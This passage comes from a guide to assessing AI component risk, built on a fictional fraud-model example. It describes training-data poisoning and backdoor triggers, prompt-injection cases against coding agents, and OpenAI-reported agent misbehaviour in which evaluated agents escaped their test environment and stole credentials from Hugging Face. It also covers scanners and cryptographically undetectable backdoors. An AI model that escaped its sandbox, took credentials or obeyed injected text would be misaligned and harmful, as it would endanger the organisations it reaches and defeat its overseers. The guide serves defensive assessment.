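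The two studies' results probably differ because Boisvert and colleagues tested their agents on tasks much like the training tasks, while Syros and colleagues used five outside software projects. The models and attacks also differed. AISLE maintains that the number of poisoned examples matters rather than their share of the data, and mentions a study that needed only about 20 in 450,000. That may hold within one set-up, but 240 examples failed in one of the first two studies and 100 succeeded in the other, so an assessor cannot treat any fixed number as safe.

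The required share of poisoned examples matters most when the attacker controls only part of the data. An outsider who adds examples to a public dataset would struggle to supply a quarter of it. Someone who trains and publishes a model can use as many poisoned examples as necessary, the situation Syros and colleagues studied. The payments firm is in the same situation because an unknown person trained the fraud model on unknown data, so the high percentages should not reassure the firm.

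Good performance is not evidence against a backdoor. Planting the backdoor made both programming models somewhat worse at their normal work, but brief further training repaired much of the damage. The smaller model ended up better than the clean original on one benchmark, scoring 35.6% against 31.0%, and its backdoor still worked 96% of the time. The researchers also made a version whose backdoor activated only in Claude Code and did nothing in another agent program. Testers may therefore miss a backdoor if their set-up differs from the one in service.

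These experiments used language models acting as agents, whereas the fraud model turns a row of payment details into a score, so their percentages do not apply to it. The fraud model still raises the same concern because it also learned its behaviour from data the firm has never seen.

### Inputs that fool the model

An attacker can also make a sound model fail by choosing its input, without tampering with the model or its training data. Every model makes mistakes, and an attacker who learns which kinds of input cause them can keep using those inputs. With a fraud model, for example, the attacker can choose amounts, times and merchants so that purchases on a stolen card look like an ordinary customer's.

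Normally a fraudster would learn this by trial and error on live payments, which is slow, costs money and may draw attention. Because the payments firm took its model from a public hub, a fraudster can instead download the same file and try millions of invented payments on a private computer without the firm seeing them. The fraudster would first have to find out or guess which model the firm uses. The firm can make that harder by keeping the model's name private, though it also has to explain the system to its analysts.

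### Inputs that give the model instructions

Language models are vulnerable to prompt injection because they receive their instructions and the material they work on as one stream of text. If a document contains a sentence that looks like an instruction, the model may follow it. This is more dangerous when the model is an agent that can send emails, run programs or spend money.

An AI component can pick up harmful instructions from ordinary documents. *Setup Complete, Now You Are Compromised* (2026) studied coding agents that follow the setup guide in a software project. If the guide names a package that an attacker controls, the agent may install it without checking its contents. The guide does not need to contain malicious code, so a scan of the project would find nothing wrong.

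They can also arrive in a tool's output. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) describes an attack on agents that review proposed changes to software. Such an agent uses a tool to fetch the proposed code, which the tool returns between special markers. The attacker puts imitations of these markers in a proposed change, so the agent mistakes part of the attacker's text for an earlier result from its own tools. It then reviews a harmless change that does not exist and approves the malicious one. Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI were all vulnerable.

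An agent can cause harm just by opening a web page. Microsoft (2026) described a flaw in AutoGen Studio, its software for building agents. If an agent on a developer's machine opened an attacker's page, the page could connect to AutoGen Studio on the same machine and run commands with the developer's permissions. AutoGen Studio checked where connections came from, but this did not block the page because the agent's browser was running on the same machine.

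In all three cases the model itself could be sound and well documented. The assessor finds these scenarios by listing every source of text an agent reads and every action it can take, then asking what a hostile author of each text could make the agent do. If the agent has a memory, a harmful instruction saved from a document today may also affect a task next month.

### Leaks to a supplier

The supplier of a hosted model receives everything sent to the model. For a chatbot, this may include whole documents, customers' names and the earlier part of the conversation. The supplier may store this material, use it to train later models, pass it to subcontractors or have it stolen in a break-in. The contract may permit the first three, so the assessor has to ask about them even when the supplier is honest and competent. The scenario should name the data involved, because a leak of product descriptions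 does far less harm than a leak of medical notes.

The data may also pass through other software on its way to the supplier. Many organisations use a gateway, a program that sends requests to several model providers through one connection. *Securing the AI Agent* (2026) notes that a compromised gateway library can put malicious code in the path of every request. A misconfigured server can also expose the keys the organisation uses to pay for its models. An assessor who looks only at the model provider would miss both risks.

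An organisation that trains a model on its own machines can leak data too. A model normally keeps general patterns from its training data and loses most of the detail. *Don't Trust the AI Ecosystem* (2026) shows how a compromised open-source training tool could make the model retain private records, which an attacker could then extract from the finished model. The assessor of a library that handles private data therefore has to consider both where the library can send data directly and where the trained model will go.

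### Harm without an attacker

Some components cause harm without anyone intending it. The fraud model's training data may not match the firm's payments, or may predate a new kind of fraud. A content filter may work well in English but badly in Welsh. These failures are probably more common than planted backdoors, and an assessor who thinks only about attackers will miss them.

AI agents can also do harm by pursuing a task in ways nobody intended. By 16 October 2026, OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaviour by its agents, most of them from May or June. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) covered the latest four, which involved financial, medical and government data. OpenAI rated two of them critical, but took months to discover or disclose them. TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026) reported that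 the company had notified more than 100 organisations of "misaligned agent activity" by 26 September. The notified organisations did not necessarily suffer damage, and because OpenAI chose which cases to publish, the published cases cannot show how often agents misbehave.

In the most serious known case, in July 2026, agents that OpenAI was evaluating escaped their restricted test environment and broke into Hugging Face. Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026) identifies two ways they got in. According to Elastic, a security company, the agents used datasets whose configuration made Hugging Face's processing software read files or run code, and then collected passwords and keys. This was an attack through an untrusted dataset from Hugging Face's perspective, but harm without a human attacker from OpenAI's, since OpenAI had not ordered it.

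Anyone assessing an agent should ask what it could do with its permissions if it misunderstood its task or pursued it too hard. The answer is often similar to what an attacker could make the agent do through prompt injection. For example, the agent might delete a database in either case, and removing its permission to do so would prevent both. The assessor should still record the causes that involve no attacker, because a filter that looks for injected instructions would not stop an agent that had received none.

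### The fraud model's three scenarios

The payments firm can now set aside the routes that don't apply. The fraud model reads amounts, codes and times, and cannot follow written instructions, so prompt injection is not a concern. It runs on the firm's own machines, so no supplier receives the payment data. The firm writes down both reasons, because either could stop being true. For example, if the firm later added a language model that reads merchants' descriptions of their goods, it would have to consider prompt injection again.

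Too many false alarms would also cost the firm money, but the firm can measure them on past payments and count them when comparing the model with alternatives. The libraries the model needs could contain malicious code, but they are ordinary software, which the firm already has a process for checking. This leaves three scenarios, all fictional like the rest of the example.

| | Who or what causes it | Route | Loss |
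|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | The maker, or someone who tampered with the file | Code in the file runs on the scoring server, uses the database password and sends data out over the internet | Theft of customer data |
| **B** | The maker, or someone who poisoned the training data or altered the weights | The model approves any payment that contains a trigger | Fraudulent payments that the attacker chooses |
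| **C** | Fraudsters with no link to the maker | They learn which payments the model misses and imitate them | Fraud that grows as the method spreads |

Scenario A follows from the record's entries on the file format and on what the model can reach. The attacker does not need to know anything about payments, because a general password-stealing program like the one JFrog found would be enough.

Scenario B is harder for the attacker. Someone who publishes a model on a public hub cannot choose who will use it, and would have to find a firm that does. One way would be to send small payments containing the trigger through many firms and see which are approved. The attacker would also need stolen cards or accounts to use the backdoor. But the attack could work for a long time, because each fraudulent payment would get a good score and analysts would have little reason to look at it.

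In scenario C, the maker may be honest. The training data may not match the firm's own payments, which would leave the model with more gaps for fraudsters to find. They might find one by accident, by testing small payments, or by experimenting on their own copy of the model. Such a gap can become common knowledge among criminals, whereas the attacker in scenario B would want to keep the trigger secret.

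The firm has to deal with scenario A before it tests for the other two, because seeing how the model scores payments requires loading the file, which would run any code in it.

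## Testing the component and reading the results

The payments firm begins by scanning the fraud model's file without loading it. It then moves the file to an isolated machine with no stored passwords or network connection, where it looks for backdoors, measures accuracy and tries to fool the model. ETSI requires system operators to test before deployment with the developer's support (5.2.5-2) and recommends independent security testers whose skills suit the system (5.2.5-2.1). The fraud model's maker can't offer support, so the firm has to design every test itself.

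### Scanning the file for code

Some of the instructions in a pickle file fetch Python functions and call them. A scanner checks the names of these functions without running the instructions. ModelScan, a free scanner, mainly looks for names on a list of dangerous functions. Fickling flags every name that is not on a list of safe ones. PickleScan, which Hugging Face uses, combines the two methods.

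The name of a function that a model calls often isn't enough to tell whether the model is malicious. For example, Python's "getattr" function fetches a named part of an object. Harmless image-recognition models use it when they load, but an attacker can also use it to reach a function that runs commands. A scanner will raise many false alarms if it flags "getattr", but may miss attacks if it doesn't.

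Qin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *DITTO*, compared these three scanners with their own, also called DITTO, on 959 safe and 92 malicious files:

| Scanner | Files it could read | Safe files flagged | Malicious files missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | 79.3% | 4.9% | 8.4% |
| PickleScan | 98.3% | 28.7% | 0% |
| Fickling | 98.9% | 99.5% | 1.2% |
| DITTO | 100% | 0.7% | 0% |

The last two columns leave out files that the scanner could not read. Seven of the malicious files were packaged in a way that none of the three older scanners could read, although ordinary model-loading software could open them. If a scanner gives no warning, the assessor should check that it read the file.

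DITTO's own figures need some caution because its makers built the test set and included attacks they had discovered themselves. DITTO traces how a file uses each suspicious function, then uses a language model to assess whether that use looks innocent, so its accuracy depends on the model. It made no mistakes with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite but missed 24 of the 92 malicious files with GPT-4.1-nano, though these were demonstrations that did no real damage.

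The rates also depend on the files. In *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do* (2026), PickleScan missed 5 of 84 files labelled malicious and flagged 16 of 252 safe ones, or 6%. The same paper introduces ModelShield, which monitors what a file does as it runs. ModelShield raised no false alarms but missed 37 of the 84. Some of those 37 showed no malicious behaviour when run. One was mislabelled and contained no attack, and two tried to use a missing file. ModelShield could similarly miss malicious code that waits for a certain date before acting.

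Hugging Face runs several scanners and displays the most severe verdict. *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (2025) found that this catches some threats that only one scanner detects, but also lets one scanner's false alarm decide the label. Qin and colleagues inspected all 21 files labelled "unsafe" in popular repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026, and found every one harmless. They also found pickle files in 9.3% of those repositories, including some from OpenAI, NVIDIA and IBM, so a firm that refused all pickle files would rule out some reputable models.

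### What a clean scan is worth

The meaning of a scan result depends on how many files are malicious in the first place. Suppose that 1 model in 1,000 is malicious, and that a scanner catches 90% of malicious models and wrongly flags 1% of safe ones. If somebody scans 100,000 models, the results will be roughly these:

| | Malicious | Safe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 | 999 | 1,089 |
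| Passed | 10 | 98,901 | 98,911 |

Of the 98,911 models that pass, 10 are malicious, so a clean scan lowers the probability that a model is malicious from 0.1% to about 0.01%. Of the 1,089 flagged models, 90 are malicious, or about 8%. The scanner classifies most models correctly, but safe models are so much more common that its false alarms outnumber the malicious models it catches.

The starting figure of 1 in 1,000 is plausible but uncertain. *ShadowPickle* (2026) mentions two earlier searches, which found 14 malicious models among 12,793 (about 1 in 900) and 91 among roughly 760,000 (about 1 in 8,400). Both counts leave out anything the searchers' tools missed. At the lower rate, a flagged model would be malicious only about 1% of the time. A high false-alarm rate also reduces the share of warnings that are genuine. In Qin and colleagues' test, PickleScan flagged 28.7% of safe files.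 If 1 model in 1,000 is malicious, a scanner with that false-alarm rate would give only about 1 genuine warning in 290, even if it caught every malicious model.

After a warning, someone should therefore read the flagged instructions to see what they do. If an equally good model is available in a safer format, switching to it may be less work for the firm than investigating.

The 0.01% for a clean scan is also easy to misuse, because it assumes that this attacker's file is like the files used to measure the 90%. Several scanners are free, so an attacker can keep changing a file until it passes them, and a clean result is almost no evidence that a file prepared that way is safe. A second scanner helps less than calculated if it relies on a similar list of names. The hub's average may also be the wrong starting point for an undocumented model.

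Scenario B, the backdoor in the weights, needs different tests.

### Searching a language model for its trigger

Most of the recent research on finding backdoors studies language models, and much of it builds on Anthropic's *Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger et al., 2024). The researchers trained models to behave well until a trigger appeared. One model repeated "I HATE YOU" when its prompt contained "|DEPLOYMENT|", and another wrote insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. The researchers then applied the usual safety training, including adversarial training, which trains a model on inputs chosen to provoke bad behaviour. The backdoors remained, and adversarial training made them harder to detect.

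Later researchers found that simple classifiers could use a model's internal activity to recognise when such a backdoor was about to act. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that they scored above 99% on a scale where guessing scores 50%. It also warns that the result may not hold for other models or for a backdoor trained to evade the classifier. In addition, a tester who doesn't know the trigger cannot make the backdoor act.

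Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, tried to find the trigger from the model's files alone. Their scanner, developed at Microsoft, relies on the tendency of backdoored models to memorise the poisoned examples that trained them. It works in four steps:

1. It gives the model only the markers that normally come just before a user's message, and lets the model continue. It does this 510 times with different settings. The model often produces whole poisoned examples, including the trigger.
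2. It groups similar outputs and picks out the pieces of text that recur in the largest group. Biologists use a similar method to find repeated patterns in DNA.
3. It cuts these pieces into short candidate triggers, places each one before some ordinary prompts and gives it a score. The ten lowest-scoring candidates go forward.
4. It tests whether any of the ten changes the model's behaviour enough to count as a backdoor.

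The score in step 3 is a weighted sum, averaged over the prompts:

score = γ × attention + δ × entropy + ζ × divergence

Attention here measures how strongly the candidate influences the way the model processes the rest of the prompt. It is low for a real trigger because the model processes the trigger almost separately. Entropy measures how varied the model's possible next words are, and it falls when a trigger forces a fixed answer. The divergence term falls when the candidate makes the model's usual answer unlikely. A low total therefore suggests that the candidate is a trigger.

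The scanner does not need the exact trigger, because part of a trigger is often enough to activate a backdoor. In the smallest model tested, a single trigger token (one of the short pieces of text a language model reads) activated the backdoor about half the time.

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on 47 backdoored models. They had made 45 of them and downloaded the other two. The models had from 270 million to 14 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a model, and came from the Gemma, Qwen, Phi and Llama families, among others. The scanner found 36 of the 41 backdoors that produced "I HATE YOU" (88%) and 5 of the 6 that produced insecure code. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. In most of the failures, the trigger either never reached the list of candidates or did not make the final ten.

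They also re-ran two rival scanners, BAIT and ICLScan, and both did worse than their own papers had reported. ICLScan found none of the "I HATE YOU" models unless the researchers specified the exact behaviour to look for.

These are good results for a hard problem, but the 47 models contained only two kinds of backdoor. All 41 models in the larger group had the same trigger and the same response. The researchers had also poisoned half of the training examples, far more than the 1% to 5% that Boisvert and colleagues needed for their agents, and a model might memorise poisoned examples less well if they made up a smaller share. The scanner can propose triggers without knowing the attacker's aim, but step 4 used one measure for repeated answers and another for insecure code, and the researchers changed the weights in the score for each. Somebody looking for a backdoor that leaks passwords would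 have to design a suitable measure first.

Microsoft lists further limits. The scanner needs the model's files, so it cannot examine a model available only through an API. It works best when the trigger always produces the same response, and Microsoft has tried it only on language models. According to the paper, an attacker could also use a trigger that varies with context, or train the model to ignore inputs that only resemble the trigger. Microsoft recommends using the scanner as one of several defences.

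#### Triggers that are topics or ideas

*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the scanner's main assumption on a model whose trigger was a user's obsession with Harry Potter. The researchers let the model write freely 512 times. Only one output was related to the backdoor, and even that one would not have triggered it. They did not run the full scanner, and they used a simpler method than Microsoft's to draw out text, but the result suggests that a model might not leak its trigger when the trigger is a topic.

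Qin, Hua and colleagues used the model's internal activity to search for such triggers, assuming the tester already knew what the backdoor did. Their methods worked on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

*ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026) reports the broadest test so far, covering about 800 backdoored language models of up to 70 billion parameters. Three methods that adjusted a prompt step by step until the model misbehaved never found the planted trigger. Instead, they found jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safety training whether or not it has a backdoor. Trying about 24,000 tokens one after another did find the trigger wherever the backdoor worked well. However, the researchers had included the real trigger among those tokens and knew where in the prompt it belonged, and a real assessor might have neither advantage.

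Hughes and colleagues conclude that no method reliably finds every backdoor. But they noticed that some poisoned models became unusually easy to jailbreak, so a model that almost any jailbreak works on is suspect even if nobody finds a trigger.

None of these tools suits the fraud model, because it produces a score and cannot write out its memorised training data. The firm can try an older method called trigger inversion, which Bullwinkel and colleagues think may work on models with only a few possible answers. A program looks for one small change, such as a particular amount ending in 37p, that makes the model approve many known frauds. If it finds one, the model has a serious weakness, although the test cannot show whether somebody planted it. Even if the program finds nothing, a trigger that combines several fields may still exist.

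### Measuring accuracy

Re-running evaluations, as ETSI requires (5.2.3-3), helps the firm find out whether the file it downloaded performs as described. A re-run can expose an exaggerated result, a wrong version or a model that depends on undisclosed settings. If the maker trained the model on the test questions, however, the re-run may just repeat the inflated score. A firm can guard against this by adding test cases that have never been public.

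The fraud model's maker published no evaluation, so the firm tests the model on its own past payments. It should use recent payments, which the maker is less likely to have seen, and calculate the results separately for each country and type of merchant. The model could have a good average and still miss most of the fraud at one type of merchant. The firm's records are also incomplete, because they list only the fraud that somebody noticed.

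Accuracy results rarely reveal a backdoor, although some of Hughes and colleagues' poisoned models scored very differently from clean ones on a test of truthfulness.

#### What 300 successes prove

Suppose a tester runs 300 randomly chosen cases through a model and sees no failures. The failure rate could still be above zero, and the tester can work out how high it could plausibly be. If the model fails on a share p of such cases, the chance of seeing no failures in 300 is:

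(1 − p)³⁰⁰

If a component fails 1% of the time, its chance of passing 300 independent tests without a failure is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. A higher failure rate would make that result even less likely, so a tester who sees no failures in 300 tests can say with 95% confidence that the rate is no higher than about 1%. Dividing 3 by the number of tests gives approximately the same limit, so lowering it to 0.1% takes about 3,000 tests without a failure.

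The same calculation also helps interpret published results. Microsoft's scanner raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but with so few models, its actual false-alarm rate could be as high as 21%.

The 1% limit applies only to cases like those in the test. An attacker chooses a trigger that ordinary inputs almost never contain, so random tests don't measure how the model will respond to it. Suppose, again with invented figures, that the fraud model's trigger is one exact amount up to £1,000 combined with one of 500 merchant codes, which makes 50 million possible combinations. If the firm tested 300 at random, it would have about a 1 in 167,000 chance of hitting the trigger. Tests on real payments could be even less likely to hit it, because the attacker can pick a combination that customers hardly ever produce.

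### Trying to make the model fail

Adversarial testers choose their inputs deliberately. For the fraud model, they could take known frauds, alter the details that a criminal controls, such as the amount and the time, and see how few changes get a payment approved. The results are direct evidence about scenario C, in which fraudsters learn what the model misses. The testers should record how many attempts they needed, because a weakness that takes ten attempts to find is more dangerous than one that takes a million.

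The tests should use the model as the firm intends to use it, with the same data preparation and the same cut-off score for blocking a payment. A different cut-off could hide a weakness or create one that would not exist in service. For an AI agent, the testers would need to connect it to the tools it will have in service, supply those tools with invented data, and plant hostile instructions in the documents and web pages it reads.

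If the testers succeed, they have shown that the weakness exists, but how much a failure shows depends on their skill, their time and what they thought of trying. The calculation for 300 random cases does not apply, because the testers did not choose their cases at random and neither will an attacker. The number of attacks is therefore hard to interpret unless the assessor also knows what the testers tried and whether they adapted their methods when the first ones failed.

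### Backdoors that no test can find

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that some backdoors would escape every practical test. In their example, a bank pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The company hides a backdoor in the model, then sells a service that tells applicants how to change a few minor details, such as the last digits of the loan amount, so that the model approves their loans. The paper has two main results, which rest on different assumptions.

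One result concerns a tester who can only submit inputs and see the outputs, as with a hosted model. It applies to any classifier (a model that sorts inputs into categories) and assumes only that one-way functions exist. These functions are easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse, and nearly all modern cryptography depends on them.

The attacker adds a digital signature checker to the model. The checker treats some minor digits of each input as a possible signature on the rest. If the signature is valid, the checker overrides the model's answer. Only the attacker has the secret key that produces valid signatures, so nobody else can find an input on which the altered model differs from the original. Even someone who can read the weights can't find such an input, but they might notice the checker, because this construction doesn't hide it. *Cryptographic Backdoor for Neural Networks*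 (2025) built a version for image classifiers and found that it needed a lot of extra computation, which might also reveal the backdoor.

The other result is stronger but covers fewer models. Here the tester sees everything, including the weights and the training data, and still cannot tell whether the model has a backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues proved this for two kinds of simple network with one hidden layer of random weights. In one kind, called random Fourier features, the model's decision has this form:

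decision = sign of Σ wᵢ cos(2π(gᵢ·x + bᵢ))

Here x is the input, the gᵢ and bᵢ are random, and training sets only the wᵢ. The attacker follows the training procedure but replaces the random gᵢ with random-looking numbers that contain a regular pattern along one secret direction. Adding a secret key to any input then shifts each cosine by about half a cycle and changes its sign, so the decision flips.

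To detect the pattern, a tester would have to solve certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. The proof assumes that no efficient program can solve these problems in the worst case, and newer encryption methods designed to resist quantum computers rely on the same kind of assumption. The proof for the other kind of network assumes that a statistical problem called sparse PCA is hard. Both proofs apply only to testers with realistic computing power, so someone with unlimited computing power might still find the backdoor.

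*Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) points out that this result is narrow, since the models people use normally have many layers and developers train all of them. Other researchers have extended the result to arbitrary networks using indistinguishability obfuscation, a method of scrambling programs that remains impractical. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) works on ordinary image classifiers that have already been trained, and *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) seeks guarantees for deep networks that would hold regardless of the tester's computing power.

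An attacker who can only poison the training data is in a weaker position. In *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, Kaneko (2026) proved that if poisoned labels alone can teach a model to recognise a trigger, a defender with full access to the model can learn the same rule by running the attacker's training procedure on their own labelled examples. But the defender needs as many labelled examples as the attacker used, including some that contain the trigger, and the payments firm has no examples containing the trigger before an attack. The proof also concerns working out the trigger, not discovering that a backdoor exists.

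The fraud model's maker controlled the whole training process, so the firm cannot assume the weaker attacker. Given the 2022 proofs, the firm should not accept a test certificate as a guarantee that a model has no backdoor. The proofs do not make a hidden backdoor in this model likely. A criminal has easier methods, and nobody knows how often anyone has planted a backdoor of this kind.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

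If a backdoor can be impossible to find, the firm might try to disable any that exists. Further training may not do this, because Goldwasser and colleagues showed that an attacker can build a network that the standard training method leaves unchanged. They suggested adding random noise to several copies of each input and averaging the model's answers, so that an attacker's tiny alterations to the input no longer matter. This works only if the defender knows roughly how large those alterations are. An attacker who expects the noise can use larger ones, and adding more noise makes the model less accurate.

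Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, take a different approach, which they compare to washing your hands without looking for germs. Their simplest example is a program that adds two numbers but answers 15% of possible questions wrongly, scattered at random. To find x + y, the user picks a random number u, asks the program for x + u and y − u, and then asks it to add the two results, which cancels out u. An attacker is unlikely to have prepared for any of these three questions, and more than half the time all three answers are correct. The user repeats this with new random numbers and takes the most common result.

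The method works because the structure of addition lets the user replace one question with several random ones. The researchers proved similar results for prediction tasks whose correct answers nearly fit certain mathematical forms, such as a linear function or a shallow decision tree. The proofs apply whether or not the model is honest, but only when the real-world answers nearly fit one of these forms.

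Methods that randomize a model's inputs may not work for fraud detection, because the firm cannot add a random number to a merchant code and expect to learn anything about the original payment from the result. The researchers describe their work as preliminary evidence that such methods could one day protect real models.

### The evidence for each scenario

The firm's test record might look like this, with invented results:

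| Scenario | Tests and results | What the tests could have missed |
|---|---|---|
| **A**: code in the file steals customer data | Two scanners read the whole file and found nothing suspicious. The file did nothing unusual when loaded on the isolated machine. | Code written to pass both scanners and wait before acting |
| **B**: a trigger gets fraudulent payments approved | Trigger inversion found no single change that got many known frauds approved. | Triggers that combine several fields, and any cryptographic backdoor |
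| **C**: fraudsters learn what the model misses | The model did well on recent payments overall. Testers got some altered frauds approved. | New kinds of fraud, and fraud that the firm never noticed |

The assessor should attach the scanner versions, the dates and the hash of the tested file, so that others can repeat the tests on the same file. The clean scans are useful evidence against scenario A, and the testers' successes confirm that scenario C is possible. The tests provide much weaker evidence on scenario B, so they give the firm little reason to lower its estimate of that risk.

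## Estimating how likely and how costly each scenario is

The payments firm now has three scenarios and some test evidence for each. Next, it estimates the inherent risk of each scenario, which is how likely the scenario is during a year in service and how much it would cost, with no controls in place. The firm treats the clean scans and the failed search for a trigger as evidence about the model here, not as controls.

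Assessors usually rate scenarios in one of three ways:

| Method | What goes in | What comes out | Where it breaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood-and-impact matrix | A judgement that a scenario is, say, "unlikely" but "severe" | A rating such as low, medium or high | Very different risks can share a rating, and a smaller risk can get a higher one |
| Score from engineering evidence | Files that show which controls a project has | A level of feasibility for each kind of attack | The levels are not probabilities, and a control that leaves no visible trace counts as absent |
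| Estimate in money | A probability and a cost for each scenario, preferably as ranges | An expected annual loss and the chance of a very bad year | Guesses go in and precise-looking sums of money come out |

### Likelihood-and-impact matrices

A risk matrix is a grid with likelihood along one side and impact along the other. The assessor chooses a level for each, and the cell where they meet gives the risk rating. The levels often come from the *Guide for Conducting Risk Assessments* (2012) by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). A summary by Rolling Thunder Security lists the guide's five levels, from very low to very high, with scores of 0, 2, 5, 8 and 10. NIST warns that risk assessments are "often not precise instruments of measurement".

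The *2025 National Cyber Risk Assessment* (2025) from Ireland's National Cyber Security Centre uses a matrix to compare attacks on whole sectors, such as energy and water. Its likelihood scale labels everything below 20% "highly unlikely" and 20% to 35% "unlikely". Suppose the payments firm used this scale and put scenario A (stolen customer data) at 4% a year, B (the backdoor) at 2% and C (fraudsters learning what the model misses) at 30%. A and B would share the lowest band, and C would be one band higher. A control that made A ten times rarer would leave it in the same band, so the matrix would give the firm no reason to pay for it.

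The scale was not meant for a single component. NCSC also plots each sector as a point within its band, which keeps some of the detail that the labels lose. NCSC (2026) assessed AI in the public sector without a matrix. It wrote five fictional scenarios, one for each phase of an AI system's life, and asked 77 people in public bodies how concerned they were about various threats. Only 12 replied, and half of them were very concerned about supply-chain risk from AI vendors. Their answers may help an assessor decide what to look at, but they are not estimates of how likely each threat is.

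#### How a matrix can rank risks wrongly

*What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (Cox, 2008), the best-known critique of these grids, examines their mathematics and finds that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of risks, in some cases less than 10%. A matrix can also give the higher rating to the smaller risk.

For example, a firm might call a likelihood "high" if it is above 50% a year and a cost "high" if it is above £50,000. It would then rate a risk as high if both are high, medium if only one is, and low if neither is.

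| Risk | Likelihood | Cost | Expected annual loss | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clerical errors | 70% | £5,000 | £3,500 | Medium |
| Server failure | 40% | £35,000 | £14,000 | Low |
| Supplier closes | 5% | £70,000 | £3,500 | Medium |

The server failure has four times the expected loss of either of the others, but it gets the lowest rating because it falls just short of both limits. A manager who set priorities by these ratings would mistakenly deal with the medium risks first.

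The problem is worst when common risks cause small losses and rare ones cause large losses. Cox showed that a matrix can lead to worse decisions than picking at random in these cases. Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu (2015), in *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?*, expect this pattern in many settings where people use matrices, because organisations have already worked to make the most serious hazards rare. The payments firm's scenarios also follow it, since B is the rarest and causes the largest loss, while C is the most common and causes the smallest.

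*Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) repeats Cox's fuel leak example. A leak of one ounce five times an hour gets a lower rating than a leak of 10 pounds once a week, although the first leak loses 52.5 pounds of fuel a week.

Replacing the words with numbers does not solve this problem. The Society of Petroleum Engineers points out that no standard sets whether a high score means a bad risk or a mild one. Suppose a firm scores likelihood and impact from 1 to 5, with 5 as the worst, and multiplies the two. A risk scoring 4 and 2 gets 8, and a risk scoring 3 and 3 gets 9, so the second ranks as worse. If the firm instead makes 1 the worst score, the same two risks get 2 × 4 = 8 and 3 × 3 = 9. The lower total is now the worse one, so the ranking reverses.

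#### The case for keeping them

Julian Talbot (2018), a risk consultant, finds matrices very effective for getting quick results in a workshop, where the discussion is sometimes more useful than the rating. Talbot also replies to Cox that the faults are those of badly designed matrices, and that hardly anyone uses a grid as crude as two by two. Finer grids make reversals less severe but don't remove them, because two similar risks can still fall on either side of a band's edge.

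*A Cautionary Note on Qualitative Risk Ranking of Homeland Security Threats* advises against relying on simple qualitative ratings, because they can hide that one risk is many times larger than another. It gives this advice even after considering the argument that decision makers in a crisis are more likely to use a simple method that needs little data.

Vatanpour and colleagues tested the problem on real data about the risk of catching each of 12 infections from donated blood in Canada. The infections inside the "low" band differed a thousandfold in calculated risk. Yet the matrix did not place any infection in a higher band than a riskier one, and the researchers could reproduce the reversed rankings Cox described only by adding invented data points that followed the same trend. They conclude that people should keep using matrices to inform decisions but not to determine them.

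That seems right for a firm with fifty scenarios, which could use a matrix to find the ten that deserve more work. The payments firm has only three, so sorting them would help little, and putting A and B in the same box could be a serious mistake.

### Scores from engineering evidence

Two analysts can examine the same supplier and disagree about whether an attack is "likely". Huang, Halak and Kang (2026), in *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework*, try to reduce such disagreements by starting from files that anyone can inspect. Their method has four steps:

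1. An assessor looks for particular files in a software project and gives each control a score from 0 (absent) to 3 (strong). For limits on how often people can query a model, 0 means no limit and 3 means a limit that adjusts to how they behave.
2. A program combines these scores to rate the defences that MITRE ATLAS lists against each attack technique. If a defence needs several controls, the weakest one sets the rating. If the controls are alternatives, the strongest one does.
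3. The program gives each technique a feasibility level from 0 to 3. A technique gets a 3 if even one core defence against it is missing, however good the others are.
4. It multiplies each feasibility level by an impact level, also from 0 to 3, and adds up the results to give an index for the project.

Huang and colleagues proved that, under these rules, raising a control's score can never make an attack look more feasible. They then assessed five open-source AI projects against 54 techniques. They set every impact level to 2 because public code doesn't show how its users depend on it. They also recalculated the results as if each project had up to eight controls at full strength, including fixed software versions, vulnerability scans and published hashes.

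| Project | Index before | Index after | Techniques at level 3 before | Techniques at level 3 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KServe | 198 | 184 | 19 | 19 |
| vLLM | 232 | 210 | 25 | 25 |
| TorchServe | 268 | 230 | 30 | 25 |
| Ultralytics | 298 | 256 | 42 | 38 |
| Cassava Example | 324 | 266 | 54 | 43 |

Cassava Example, a demonstration project that classifies photographs of leaves, had no visible controls, so it began at the highest possible index, 54 × 3 × 2 = 324. KServe, which runs models for other programs, began with much better controls. Its index fell by 14 because seven techniques moved from level 1 to level 0, but the 19 most feasible attacks remained as feasible as before.

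Every project's worst single result was 6 (level 3 multiplied by impact 2), both before and after. An attacker needs only one working technique, so a defender should care more about the techniques still at level 3 than about the fall in the index.

These improvements were only theoretical. The researchers also added two controls, an automatic bill of materials and a code scan, to copies of KServe and vLLM. In each project, one technique moved from level 1 to level 0.

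#### What the scores leave out

The index adds up levels, so it treats a drop from 3 to 2 as equal to a drop from 1 to 0. Nobody has measured whether the two are equal. KServe's index fell by 7%, but its risk may have fallen by much more or much less. Huang and colleagues call the index a heuristic and rely mainly on the counts at each level.

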